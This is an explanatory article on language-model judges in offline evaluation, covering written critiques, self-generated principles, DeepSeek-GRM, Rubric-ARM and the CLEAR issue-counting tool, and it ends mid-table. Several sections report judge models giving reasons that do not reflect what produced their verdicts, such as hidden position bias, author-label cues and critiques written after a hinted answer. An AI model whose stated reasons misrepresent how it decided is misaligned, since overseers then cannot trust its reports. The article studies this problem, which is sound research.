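# Generated critiques and principles in the offline evaluation of language models

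## Scores, judges and written reasons

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that answers questions and follows instructions in text. Developers, researchers and government institutes test these models before people rely on them. Much of the work they test is open-ended, with no single right answer, so they increasingly use a second language model, called a judge model, to mark the answers. The judge model gives a verdict, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. With the verdict, it can also give a critique, which is a written assessment of the answer that includes its reasons. A principle is a general standard, put in words, that the judge model uses to judge answers, such as "state the limits of the evidence".

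Many researchers expect these written reasons to make evaluation more transparent, because a reader can see why an answer lost marks. But the reasons could make evaluation look more transparent while misleading readers about how the judge reached its verdicts.

### An example

Suppose a developer gives two models the same invented prompt: "A survey of 400 office workers found that those who walk at lunchtime sleep better. Will a lunchtime walk help me sleep?"

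Answer A reads: "Perhaps. The walkers slept better, but people who already sleep well may have more energy for walking, so you can't tell from the survey which causes which."

Answer B reads: "Yes. The survey of 400 workers proves that a lunchtime walk improves sleep. Walk for twenty minutes and you should notice a difference within a week."

A grader that outputs only numbers might return 8 out of 10 for A and 4 for B. The developer learns which answer did better and roughly by how much, but not whether B lost marks for treating a survey as proof, for the twenty minutes, or for its tone.

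A judge model that writes its reasons might begin with two principles, "state the limits of the evidence" and "add no facts that the source does not contain". Its critique could then run: "Answer A points out that the survey cannot show cause, and offers another explanation. Answer B calls the survey proof, and its twenty minutes and one week appear nowhere in the prompt." The verdict is again 8 and 4. The numbers are the same as before, but the developer now has several statements to check against the two answers. (A rubric goes further than principles: it lists specific criteria for this one prompt, often with weights, and the judge checks each separately.)

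### Offline evaluation, live testing and training

Offline evaluation means testing a model on a fixed set of prompts and stored answers, outside live use and training. The developer might collect answers to 500 prompts like the one about sleep, store them, and have a judge model grade them; a different judge can grade the same answers next year. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester puts each question separately to a model with no memory of earlier exchanges.

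In live testing, developers monitor the product as real users use it, or run A/B tests, which give different users different versions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) treats offline and live tests as complementary, with offline tests catching known kinds of failure before release and live tests finding kinds that nobody had thought to test for. In its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic similarly says that automated tests are fast, repeatable and harmless to users, but can give false confidence if they don't match real use.

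Offline answers can differ greatly from the answers users receive. Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Google's Gemini, who pasted set prompts into their own logged-in accounts, where the chatbot may draw on a user's history. When the prompt asked for companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of offline answers and 35% of the answers users received. A critique of a stored answer may therefore describe an answer that few real users would get. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) concludes that an offline measure can inform live decisions only if somebody has measured its link to live outcomes.

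The same judge may grade answers in offline evaluation and during training, but only training uses the scores to change the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Much of the evidence on critiques comes from research on training, where a judge can be useful without being accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions using either true/false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they were no more accurate overall. Their advantage seems to have come largely from breaking ties between answers, which gave the training algorithm more signal.

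### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark score is a single number summarizing a model's results on a fixed test. For MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, it is the share of correct answers over about 16,000 questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many such tests on a common scale, uses these averages because results on individual questions are not available for many benchmarks.

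*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) shows that an average score can misrepresent broad competence when a model is strong in some subject areas of a test and weak in others. An average can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes the net change in a score, which is the mean change per question, from the mean absolute change, which ignores whether each answer got better or worse. In one released dataset, where researchers had added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, the median net change across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark was 0.68 percentage points in either direction, and the median of the second measure was 6.78 points. Changes of about this size would occur if, out of 1,000 questions, 37 went from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong.

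A score may also be wrong because the grading is faulty. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench. A researcher then examined the grading and found, among other faults, that it rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive software set-up around the model, the score was 95%. The 42% figure alone could not have revealed the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI evaluators from ten governments, says in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that summary statistics are insufficient on their own, and asks testers to keep full logs, including the judge model's.

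### Two ways to grade and three kinds of grader

In pointwise grading each answer gets its own score: 8 for A, 4 for B. In pairwise grading the judge compares two answers and chooses one: A. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, write both as functions of the judge's output R and the answers y₁ to yₙ:

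- pointwise: (S₁, …, Sₙ) = f_point(R, y₁, …, yₙ), with one score S for each answer
- pairwise: ŷ = f_pair(R, y₁, …, yₙ), where ŷ is the winning answer and n is usually 2

Pointwise grading works for any number of answers, including one. Pairwise grading needs at least two, and the winner may still be poor. It also forces a choice between equally good answers unless the designer allows ties, and people see ties often. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators chose a tie on overall quality in 13.8% of judgments and on truthfulness in 72.4%. Twelve judge models could also answer "tie" but did so far less often.

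Pointwise grading is reliable only if an 8 means the same thing from one answer to the next. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judge models score each answer twice, averaged the scores, and found that the averages often disagreed with the same judge's head-to-head choice. The format probably affects the critique too. A critique that compares A with B is likely to focus on their differences, and a fault that both answers share may go unmentioned.

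A grader used in training is usually called a reward model. Liu and colleagues sort reward models into three kinds by their output, writing S for a number and C for a critique.

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so R = S. In the example, that is the bare 8 and 4.

A semi-scalar reward model outputs R = (S, C), where S is a numerical score and C is a written critique. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the usual design as a model with two output components, one for the score and one for the critique. In some designs, the model writes the critique first and then computes the score from it.

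A generative reward model outputs only text, so its reward R is the critique C, and a simple program extracts the score S from the critique: S = f_extract(C). Liu and colleagues use whole-number scores from 1 to 10. An ordinary language model told to assess an answer and finish with a score works the same way, and Liu and colleagues class such judges as generative.

Generative models take more compute to run than scalar models of the same size. Liu and colleagues also found that theirs did worse than scalar models on some tasks with checkable answers. Generative models do give an explanation in the same text as the score, but the format doesn't guarantee that the score follows from the explanation. The 4 for Answer B could depend on features of the answer that don't appear in the critique.

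### Why people expect written reasons to help

Researchers moved towards text partly because they were dissatisfied with bare numbers. *RubricBench* (2026) describes early reward models as compressing preferences into single opaque scores, and says researchers turned to generative reward models to make grading easier to interpret. Wu likewise calls critiques more expressive and interpretable than numbers.

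In its guide, Anthropic advises developers to read the records of failed tasks to see whether the model made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer. A critique beside each verdict ought to make this faster. Liu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the principles on which a model loses could together form a readable account of its weaknesses.

Evidence is mixed on whether asking for reasons also improves a judge's verdicts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which it brought a judge's scores closer to human ones. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement with people by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "A", "B" and "tie". They found that asking for reasons raised agreement by 1.4 points on average when the judge assessed all five criteria at once, but lowered it by 1.5 when the judge took each criterion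 separately. The gain came mostly from three weak judges that had often failed to give a usable verdict.

Chehbouni and colleagues' more serious complaint is that the studies they cite credit written reasons with making judges more transparent, but none examined whether those reasons were what led to the judgments. At most, the studies checked that the explanations were coherent or stable, which shows only that they look plausible.

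### Correct, consistent, faithful

"Good reasons" can mean at least three things.

Critique correctness means that a critique's claims about the answer are true and cover what matters. A critique that noted only that Answer A opens with the word "Perhaps" would be true but would not cover what matters.

Critique–verdict consistency is whether the critique, as written, supports the verdict given with it.

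Faithfulness is whether the critique names the factors that in fact produced the verdict.

Each of these is distinct from the accuracy of the verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes recent findings that correct verdicts can come with unreliable reasons.

A critique can have any one of the three properties without the other two. Each row below gives an example from the judge model's comparison of the two answers about sleep.

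| Critique | Verdict | What produced the verdict | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A points out that the survey cannot show cause. B calls it proof and adds figures that are not in the prompt." | B | A label naming a sleep doctor as B's author | Correct |
| "B misstates the number of workers in the survey, so A is more reliable." | A | A came first on the page | Consistent |
| "The twenty minutes decide this. The figure comes from the survey, but the question did not ask for advice, so it counts against B." | B | The twenty minutes; without them the verdict is A | Faithful |

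The first critique is accurate and argues for the answer that lost. The second supports its verdict with a false statement, since B gives the number correctly. The third is the oddest. It names the detail that decided the matter, but it is wrong about where the figure came from and argues against its own verdict. (A stricter definition of faithfulness would also require the critique to get the direction of the effect right.)

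The causes in the table are plausible. When Mikhailov and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons. The doctor's label is a cue, which is information irrelevant to quality that a researcher adds to test whether it changes the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which language models relied on hidden cues without mentioning them in their stated reasoning.

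Correctness and faithfulness also need different checks. A reader can test correctness by comparing the critique with the answers. Testing faithfulness requires running the judge again with the label removed or the order of the answers swapped, to see whether the verdict changes. The original critique, with scores of 8 and 4, would read the same whether B's overclaiming or the answers' order had produced the verdict.

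Consistency is the easiest to test, because the critique and the verdict are enough. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) used a second model to label each pair as consistent, contradictory or unclear, with instructions to ignore whether the code under review was any good. It is also a low bar. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people judges' written reasons without the prompt or the answers, and asked which answer the reasons favoured. Where the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers still recovered that verdict from 87% of the texts, and the human choice from 2%. The judges had argued clearly for the wrong answer. ("Wrong" here means at odds with one annotator's label, which a colleague or project lead then reviewed.)

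Consistency between a critique and its verdict does not show that the critique influenced the verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that wrote the critique first with judges that gave the verdict first. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict matched it more often than critiques written before it, even though the later critiques could not have influenced the verdict.

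A person or model that only asks whether an explanation sounds right may catch very little of this. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three judge models on explanations that 20 models, including the judges, had given for refusing requests. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations whose advice would have got the request allowed from the rest, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did slightly worse at predicting the explanations' fidelity, scoring 0.54 to 0.56.

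## How a judge learns to write its own principles and critiques

Any capable language model will write principles and a critique when prompted, but they may do little to make its verdicts more accurate. In April 2025, Liu and colleagues published Self-Principled Critique Tuning, a method for training a model to write more useful ones. They named the resulting judge DeepSeek-GRM (GRM stands for generative reward model), and researchers have since often compared their own judges with it. Its main version has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and starts from Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google.

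### What the judge writes

DeepSeek-GRM receives a prompt and one or more answers, and generates a single text. The text contains principles written for that prompt, each with a percentage weight, followed by a critique of the answers under those principles and then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. For the question about lunchtime walks, the principles might be "states the limits of the evidence (50%)", "adds no facts (30%)" and "is easy to follow (20%)".

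The judge's instructions already contain four general criteria that Liu and colleagues wrote: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The instructions also describe what earns a high or a low score on each. The judge adds more specific principles and assigns their weights.

In the simplest case somebody else supplies the principles, p₁ to pₘ, and the judge only writes the critique C:

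C ~ r_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ, p₁, …, pₘ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the answers, and r_θ is the judge with its parameters θ. The sign "~" means that the judge samples its text, choosing each word partly at random, so a second run can produce a different critique. Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which people write the principles by hand, follows this pattern. Liu and colleagues object that handwritten lists are limited in scope and inflexible, and so they have the judge write the principles too:

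- principles: (p₁, …, pₘ) ~ p_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ)
- critique: C ~ r_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ, p₁, …, pₘ)
- scores: (S₁, …, Sₙ) = f_extract(C)

The functions p_θ and r_θ are the same model with the same parameters, used at two points in one text. Since the judge reads the answers before it writes the principles, it can choose standards that distinguish between the answers. It could also choose standards that suit an answer it already prefers, and a reader would have trouble telling which it had done.

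### A test of principles before training

Before training anything, Liu and colleagues checked whether principles help existing models. They used two sets of paired answers with the better answer labeled. Chat Hard, from the RewardBench test, contains difficult conversational comparisons, and IFEval contains answers that have to follow exact instructions. Each model judged the pairs without principles, with principles it had written, and with a filtered set. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

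| Judge and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles. Gemma, a weaker judge, gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard and nothing on IFEval.

The filtered column shows better results, but the filter used the true labels. GPT-4o wrote principles and scores four times for each pair, and the researchers kept the principles whose scores agreed with the label. A real evaluation needs a judge because it lacks those labels. A principle can also pass the filter because it reveals which answer won. For example, "A good answer opens by expressing uncertainty" would select Answer A in the sleep example, but it is a poor general standard. Gemma also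 had the advantage of reading principles written by a stronger model.

The filtered scores suggest how much a judge could gain from well-chosen principles. Even with help from the labels, GPT-4o gained less than two points on either test. Liu and colleagues took this result as a reason to train a model to write good principles on its own.

### Fine-tuning on judgments with the right verdict

Training has two stages. In the first, an existing DeepSeek model judges each comparison three times, writing principles, a critique and scores. The researchers discard every judgment whose verdict is wrong. They also discard a comparison entirely if all three verdicts are right, on the grounds that it is too easy to teach much. If the label marks answer j as the best, a verdict counts as right when

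S_j > S_i for every other answer i

which means that a tie for first place counts as wrong. For a single answer to a question with a checkable solution, the score has to match the label exactly, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

The new judge then learns to imitate the roughly 186,000 judgments that remain, mixed with just over a million examples of ordinary instruction following. A judgment is included because its scores rank the right answer highest, and nothing in this stage checks its principles or critiques.

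Some comparisons were so hard that the model almost never reached the right verdict in three tries, which would have left no judgments to imitate. For these, Liu and colleagues put the correct choice in the prompt, sampled one more judgment, and kept it if the verdict was right. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

They don't analyse why, but the likely reason is that naming the winner in the prompt lets the model skip checking the solutions. A model that has to find the better of two solutions to a maths problem must check the working, and some of that checking will appear in its critique. If it already knows the winner, it can just write "Answer A's derivation is sound" and give A the higher score. The critique supports the verdict and may be true, but the model took the verdict from the hint.

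These hinted judgments still helped. The fine-tuned judge averaged 68.8% over four sets of comparisons, but 68.0% when the researchers left the hinted judgments out and 67.4% when they left out the unhinted ones instead. Training text can evidently improve a judge's verdicts even when some of the critiques in it had no effect on the verdicts they accompany.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone

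In the second stage the judge practises on about 237,000 comparisons. It writes four judgments of each, and a simple rule gives each judgment a reward r̂:

- r̂ = +1 if the verdict is right, by the same test as before
- r̂ = −1 otherwise

The training algorithm then compares each reward with the others in its group of four. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation, giving an advantage A for judgment i:

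A_i = (r̂_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the judge grades the sleep answers four times, and its scores for A and B are 8 and 4, 7 and 5, 9 and 3, and 6 and 6. A is the better answer, so the first three judgments get a reward of +1 and the tie gets −1. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the advantage is about +0.58 for each correct judgment and −1.73 for the tie. The algorithm applies each judgment's advantage to every word in it, including the principles and the critique. If the third judgment contained the false claim that Answer B misstated the number of workers, training would make that claim more likely too, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

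A penalty holds the judge close to the model it started from. Liu and colleagues use this penalty, rather than a separate reward for correct formatting, to keep the output in its three parts. When they set it too low, the judge tended to collapse on some parts of the tests.

The two stages were partly interchangeable. Reinforcement learning raised the fully fine-tuned judge's average from 68.8% to 69.9%. When the first stage used only the general instruction data, without the sampled judgments, reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1% to 68.7%. The judge could therefore gain most of the improvement from the +1 and −1 rewards alone, without examples of good judging to copy.

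### Voting over repeated judgments

Because the judge samples its text, it can grade the same answers several times under different principles. Liu and colleagues combine k such judgments by adding up the scores, which they call voting:

S*_i = S_i,1 + S_i,2 + … + S_i,k

The answers are shuffled before each judgment, so a preference for whichever comes first tends to cancel out. Adding the scores also widens the scale. Three judgments give totals from 3 to 30, and two answers that tie in one judgment will often have different totals.

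In one example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt asks for a short program that computes a number sequence. Answer 1 gives wrong numbers because it adds a stray term at the odd positions, while Answer 2 has the correct formula. The judge graded the pair three times, with the order of the answers swapped for the second and third. The table lists the scores in the original order. Its last column shows scores from a second model that Liu and colleagues use to filter out poor judgments, where higher scores mean better judgments.

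| Judgment | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The first judgment alone would have been a tie. The total correctly favours Answer 2 by 27 to 20. If the filter keeps only the two highest-rated judgments, the total is 19 to 12.

The critiques behind these numbers are less reassuring. The first says both programs contain a mistake, although Answer 2's formula is correct. The second identifies the stray term. The third, which the filter rated highest, picks the right winner but wrongly says that Answer 1 leaves out two earlier terms of the sequence, when both are in the code.

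That is unsurprising, because the filter is a scalar reward model trained on labels that record only whether each judgment's verdict was right. It therefore predicts whether a verdict is right, though Liu and colleagues describe it as identifying whether the principles and critique are correct. In its training data, a false critique with the right verdict counted as a good example.

The filter, which by default kept the better half of the judgments, improves verdicts. With eight judgments per comparison, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 70.6% without the filter and 72.0% with it; with 32, the averages were 71.0% and 72.8%. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 3.1 points from 32 unfiltered votes, measured from a single randomly sampled judgment, which scored 67.9%. But a single judgment in which the judge always chose its most probable next word scored 69.9%. Against that baseline, 32 votes add 1.1 points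 for 32 times the computation, and the filter adds another 1.8.

### How much the principles contributed

The most direct evidence is that a version of the judge that writes no principles averaged 67.5%, while the full version averaged 69.9%. The gap was 4.0 points on RewardBench (82.0% against 86.0%) and between 1.6 and 1.9 points on the other three sets.

Liu and colleagues also call principles crucial to the gains from voting, reasoning that more principles bring in more points of view. Their results support this only weakly. Eight votes raised the full judge from its single best-guess score of 69.9% to 70.6%, and the version without principles from 67.5% to 68.0%. Principles improved both the single-guess and voting scores, but voting helped the version without them nearly as much.

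In an experiment reported in an appendix, GPT-4o judged the Chat Hard and IFEval pairs again using principles from DeepSeek-GRM. It scored 78.1% and 58.3%, slightly better than with its own filtered principles, even though nobody had used the test's labels to choose the new ones. The written principles evidently contain something useful, since a different model judged better after reading them. DeepSeek-GRM, however, did worse with GPT-4o's filtered principles, scoring 77.0% and 58.5%, compared with 78.3% and 59.8% with its own.

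Liu and colleagues examined ten of the judge's errors from each test by hand. In most cases, they found that the principles were sound but the critiques contained mistakes because the judge had miscounted, missed a pattern or lacked expert knowledge. Sometimes the principles were reasonable but their weights led to the wrong verdict. A few errors seemed to come from faulty labels. Another result also suggests that the judge could produce suitable principles but often couldn't tell whether an answer met them. On a set of comparisons where one answer is verifiably correct, mostly in maths, science and coding, the judge scored 59.8%, but it scored 91.6% when the researchers gave it the correct solution to compare against.

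One of the published failures is debatable. A user had asked for a table of cheap cryptocurrencies with live prices, then complained that the prices were wrong. One answer stated that it had no live data and explained where to find it, while the other gave a new list of prices. The judge gave price accuracy the most weight of its principles, at 30%, and wrote that the second answer did well on it, though the judge could not look up prices. It still scored the first answer higher, 7 to 5. This counts as an error because the label favours the second answer, but many people would agree with the judge.

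All these scores date from 2025, and the models are from an earlier generation. DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.8% with 32 filtered votes, just above GPT-4o's 71.3%, but that comparison now has only historical interest. The comparisons between versions of the same judge remain more useful because they isolate the effect of the principles.

### Later judges and newer tests

Researchers have since changed who writes the principles, when, and from what information. Many now report results on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Except in the ties category, each case has one good answer and three worse ones, so a judge that guesses is right a quarter of the time.

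*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the judge classify each prompt as conversation or reasoning before grading. For conversation, the judge writes a weighted rubric and justifies it. For reasoning, such as maths or coding, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution. This seems a sensible response to the kind of failure DeepSeek-GRM showed, where the judge has adequate standards but can't check the work.

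Training again begins with imitation and continues with a reward of +1 or −1 for the verdict. For the imitation stage, Chen and colleagues gave stronger models the labelled winner and asked them to explain why it was better, so the explanations could contain the same shortcuts as hinted judgments.

Their step-by-step comparison on the original RewardBench suggests how much the rubrics add. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for the right verdict, raised the score to 89.5%, which was most of the total gain. Asking for rubrics or solutions added 0.6 points, bringing it to 90.1%. Sorting the prompts then raised it to 90.8%, and the imitation stage to 91.4%.

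Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, split the job between two models in a system called Rubric-ARM. One writes a rubric r from the prompt x, and the other applies it to two answers, producing an explanation c and a verdict o:

- rubric: r ~ π_r(x)
- judgment: (c, o) ~ π_j(x, y₁, y₂, r)

Unlike DeepSeek-GRM, the rubric writer never sees the answers, so it cannot tailor its criteria to favour one of them. Its reward is 1 if the judge reaches the right verdict using its rubric, and 0 otherwise. The judge receives the same reward plus a format reward, which requires it to address every criterion before deciding. Training alternates between the two models, starting with the judge. Starting with the rubric writer instead lowered the average over ten sets of comparisons from 74.8% to 72.4%, probably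 because a poor judge gives the rubric writer misleading feedback.

Rubric-ARM's rubrics separate hard rules from softer principles. One prompt describes the suffering that wars cause, then asks whether a thumb war is violent. For this prompt, Rubric-ARM's first hard rule was that the answer must address thumb wars. Rubric-ARM chose the answer that did, while a judge without a rubric chose an answer about armed conflict.

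On RewardBench 2, Rubric-ARM scored 41.9% for precise instruction following and 89.4% for focus. The model it started from scored 21.9% and 56.6% when Xu and colleagues only prompted it to write and apply rubrics, and a version of RM-R1 of similar size scored 20.6% and 76.2%. Despite this large improvement, Rubric-ARM still misjudged most of the cases that tested precise instruction following.

Xu and colleagues also tested rubrics without any special training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google, judged answers directly and then with rubrics that another commercial model had written. With rubrics, its average over the ten sets rose from 64.9% to 71.3%, and its score for precise instructions rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. Its score on a set of ordinary chat comparisons fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Rubrics seem to help most when the prompt has specific requirements that a judge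 might overlook. They can make judgments worse when people's preferences are looser.

Writing useful rubrics is harder in specialist subjects. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) had models write a brief rubric for each legal query before comparing the answers, and found no consistent improvement. It attributes this to models using broad criteria that would fit almost any question, whereas human experts write rubrics about the legal issue at hand. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) changes how the rubric is written by drawing the criteria from several roles instead of a single writer.

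*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares published judges with versions of one small model, Qwen3-4B, trained in different ways. The paper's own training method gives judgments with the right verdict a bonus when the critique covers key points of the kind raised in 12,000 human critiques.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for verdict and format | 62.3 |
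| Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH | 65.4 |
| RM-R1, 14 billion parameters | 65.3 |
| CE-RM-4B | 70.8 |
| UniRRM-14B | 72.7 |

In the first three rows, which share a starting model, rewarding the verdict helps a good deal, and rewarding the critique as well helps somewhat more. Li and colleagues include the published judges only for reference, because they had different training data and starting models. Even so, a judge with 4 billion parameters outscores RM-R1, which has 14 billion, and this suggests that the 2025 methods have quickly fallen behind.

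### Accurate verdicts and interpretable reasons

Many of these papers present written principles as improving interpretability as well as accuracy, but the scores measure only accuracy. Chen and colleagues write that RM-R1 follows its rubrics faithfully, and they support this with a worked example about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. In it, the judge gives accuracy a weight of 40% and marks one answer down for listing vision loss, on the grounds that it is untypical of the disease. Chen and colleagues count this as a correctly identified inaccuracy, but the criticism is doubtful because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. Even a flawless example would show only that the critique agrees with the written rubric.

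In the cases that Liu and colleagues print, DeepSeek-GRM assigns its principles weights such as 40% and 20% but does not score each principle separately. In two of the three judgments of the coding task, it instead scores the four general criteria from its instructions. A reader therefore cannot recompute the final score of 8 or 10 from the stated weights, and nothing in training required the judge to compute it that way.

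Some evidence suggests that what a judge writes affects its verdict. When Xu and colleagues removed the reward for going through every criterion, Rubric-ARM's score for precise instructions fell from 41.9% to 25.6%. A judge probably checks a list of demands less well if it doesn't write out each check.

The case is weaker for conversation. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compared a judge that reasons at length with one that had the same training data and starting model but gave only a verdict. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 91.2% on RewardBench and the verdict-only judge 90.4%. The reasoning judge did much better on maths and coding (98.3% to 90.9%) but worse on Chat Hard (81.1% to 85.1%). It may still have relied on the reasons it wrote, but a model can evidently judge conversational answers this well without writing any, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the reasons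 produced the verdicts.

Liu and colleagues found a more direct warning when they tested voting on a semi-scalar reward model, which outputs its score separately from the critique. Eight votes improved it by only 0.3 points. They report that the critiques changed a lot from one sample to the next but the scores hardly varied. If very different critiques of the same answer lead to nearly the same score, much of their content can't be determining it.

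Training for accuracy may also pull a rubric away from what experts care about. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares two rubric writers on the prompt "how to drink water", one trained only by imitation and the other by imitation and then reinforcement learning. The first writer's rubric matched three of the experts' criteria, and the second's matched only one. This is a single prompt with one sampled rubric from each writer, and the matching was strict. For example, "sufficiently clear and organized to be followed" did not count as asking for a clear step-by-step structure. But when a rubric writer's reward depends on the verdict, training favors criteria that lead its judge to the right answer, whether or not an expert would list them.

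## From many critiques to a list of a model's weaknesses

A developer who has a judge grade 1,000 answers gets back 1,000 critiques, too many to read with care. An issue list, which summarizes the model's recurring faults and gives a count for each, would be more useful. To produce one, a person or, more usually, another language model has to pick out the faults, group those that describe the same problem, and count them. Each step can introduce errors that don't show in the finished list.

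### Collecting the principles behind each loss

In an appendix on future research, Liu and colleagues suggest a quick but untested way to list a model's weaknesses. They propose collecting the principles from every prompt on which the model does worse than another, since the principles on which it loses could show where it is weak.

As a procedure for finding the weaknesses of model A by comparing it with model B, it might run as follows:

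1. Store both models' answers to N prompts.
2. For each prompt i, have the judge write principles, a critique, and the scores S_A,i and S_B,i.
3. Keep the prompts that A lost: L = {i : S_A,i < S_B,i}.
4. Pool the principles that the judge wrote for the prompts in L.
5. Merge principles that mean the same, such as "be accurate" and "get the facts right".
6. Count how many lost prompts invoke each merged principle, and put the most frequent at the top.

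Liu and colleagues describe only the pooling. The merging and counting are additions, but some version of them is necessary because the judge writes new principles for every prompt and may word the same standard differently each time. The list would also depend on the choice of B. If B is much stronger than A, A will lose on nearly every prompt, and the pooled principles will include all the standards the judge applies.

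### Why the count needs a comparison

Suppose A loses 400 of 1,000 comparisons and wins or ties the other 600. The judge invokes "accuracy" and "format" this often:

| Principle | In A's 400 losses | In the other 600 | A's loss rate when the judge invokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 300 (75%) | 450 (75%) | 40% |
| Format | 120 (30%) | 60 (10%) | 67% |

The number of times the judge mentions a criterion is not enough to identify it as a weakness of model A. The judge mentions accuracy 300 times and format only 120 times, but A loses 40% of the comparisons that involve accuracy, the same share as it loses overall. The judge is therefore no more likely to mention accuracy when A loses than when it doesn't, presumably because accuracy matters for most prompts. Format is better evidence of a weakness, because A loses two-thirds of the comparisons in which it comes up.

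A simple ratio captures the difference:

ratio = share of losses that invoke the principle / share of other comparisons that invoke it

The ratio is 0.75 / 0.75 = 1 for accuracy and 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 for format. The proposal uses only the lost comparisons, so it discards half of what is needed to calculate it.

Even a ratio of 3 doesn't prove that A formats its answers badly. The judge may mention format mainly when a prompt asks for a table, and A may lose those comparisons because it puts wrong numbers in its tables.

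DeepSeek-GRM's single overall score for each answer can't settle the matter. Suppose the principles are accuracy (50%), format (30%) and clarity (20%), and A's answer scores 6. Even if the judge had worked out the score strictly from its weights, the 6 could have come from an inaccurate answer or a badly formatted one:

- accuracy 4, format 8, clarity 8: 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 6
- accuracy 8, format 2, clarity 7: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 6

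The pooled principles would be identical in both cases. The critique might show where the response lost points, but the proposal collects only the principles.

One remedy is to have the judge decide each principle separately. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) includes instructions for turning a judge's free-form reasoning into a list of principles, each with supporting quotations or paraphrases and a sub-verdict on which answer did better. A developer could then count only the principles on which A lost. The sub-verdicts would also need checking, since they can be wrong even when the final verdict is correct.

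### CLEAR: counting the faults in critiques

Working systems mostly start from critiques. This avoids much of the difficulty with "accuracy", because a principle is a standard that applies to an answer, whereas a critique can name a fault that the judge found in it. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, present an open-source tool from IBM and the Hebrew University that works in five steps:

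1. The tested model answers each prompt x_n in a dataset.
2. A judge writes a critique t_n of each answer and gives it a score s_n, where 1 is perfect.
3. A language model shortens every critique whose score is below 1 to a brief summary.
4. A language model reads up to 150 of these summaries and proposes recurring issues, then removes duplicates. The list ends up with between 3 and 15 issues.
5. A language model matches each critique to one or more issues. The tool counts the matches and links every issue to the answers behind it.

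The links let a developer open an issue and read the individual answers, which a pooled list of principles would not offer.

Yehudai and colleagues tried the tool on TechQA, a set of technical support questions that a model answers from supplied documents. GPT-4o judged the answers without seeing reference answers. It flagged 48.1% of those from Mixtral 8x7B and 23.4% of those from Phi-4, both open models. The five most frequent issues for each were:

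| Mixtral 8x7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|
| Omission of necessary details or steps (36.3%) | Lacks completeness and necessary details (10.9%) |
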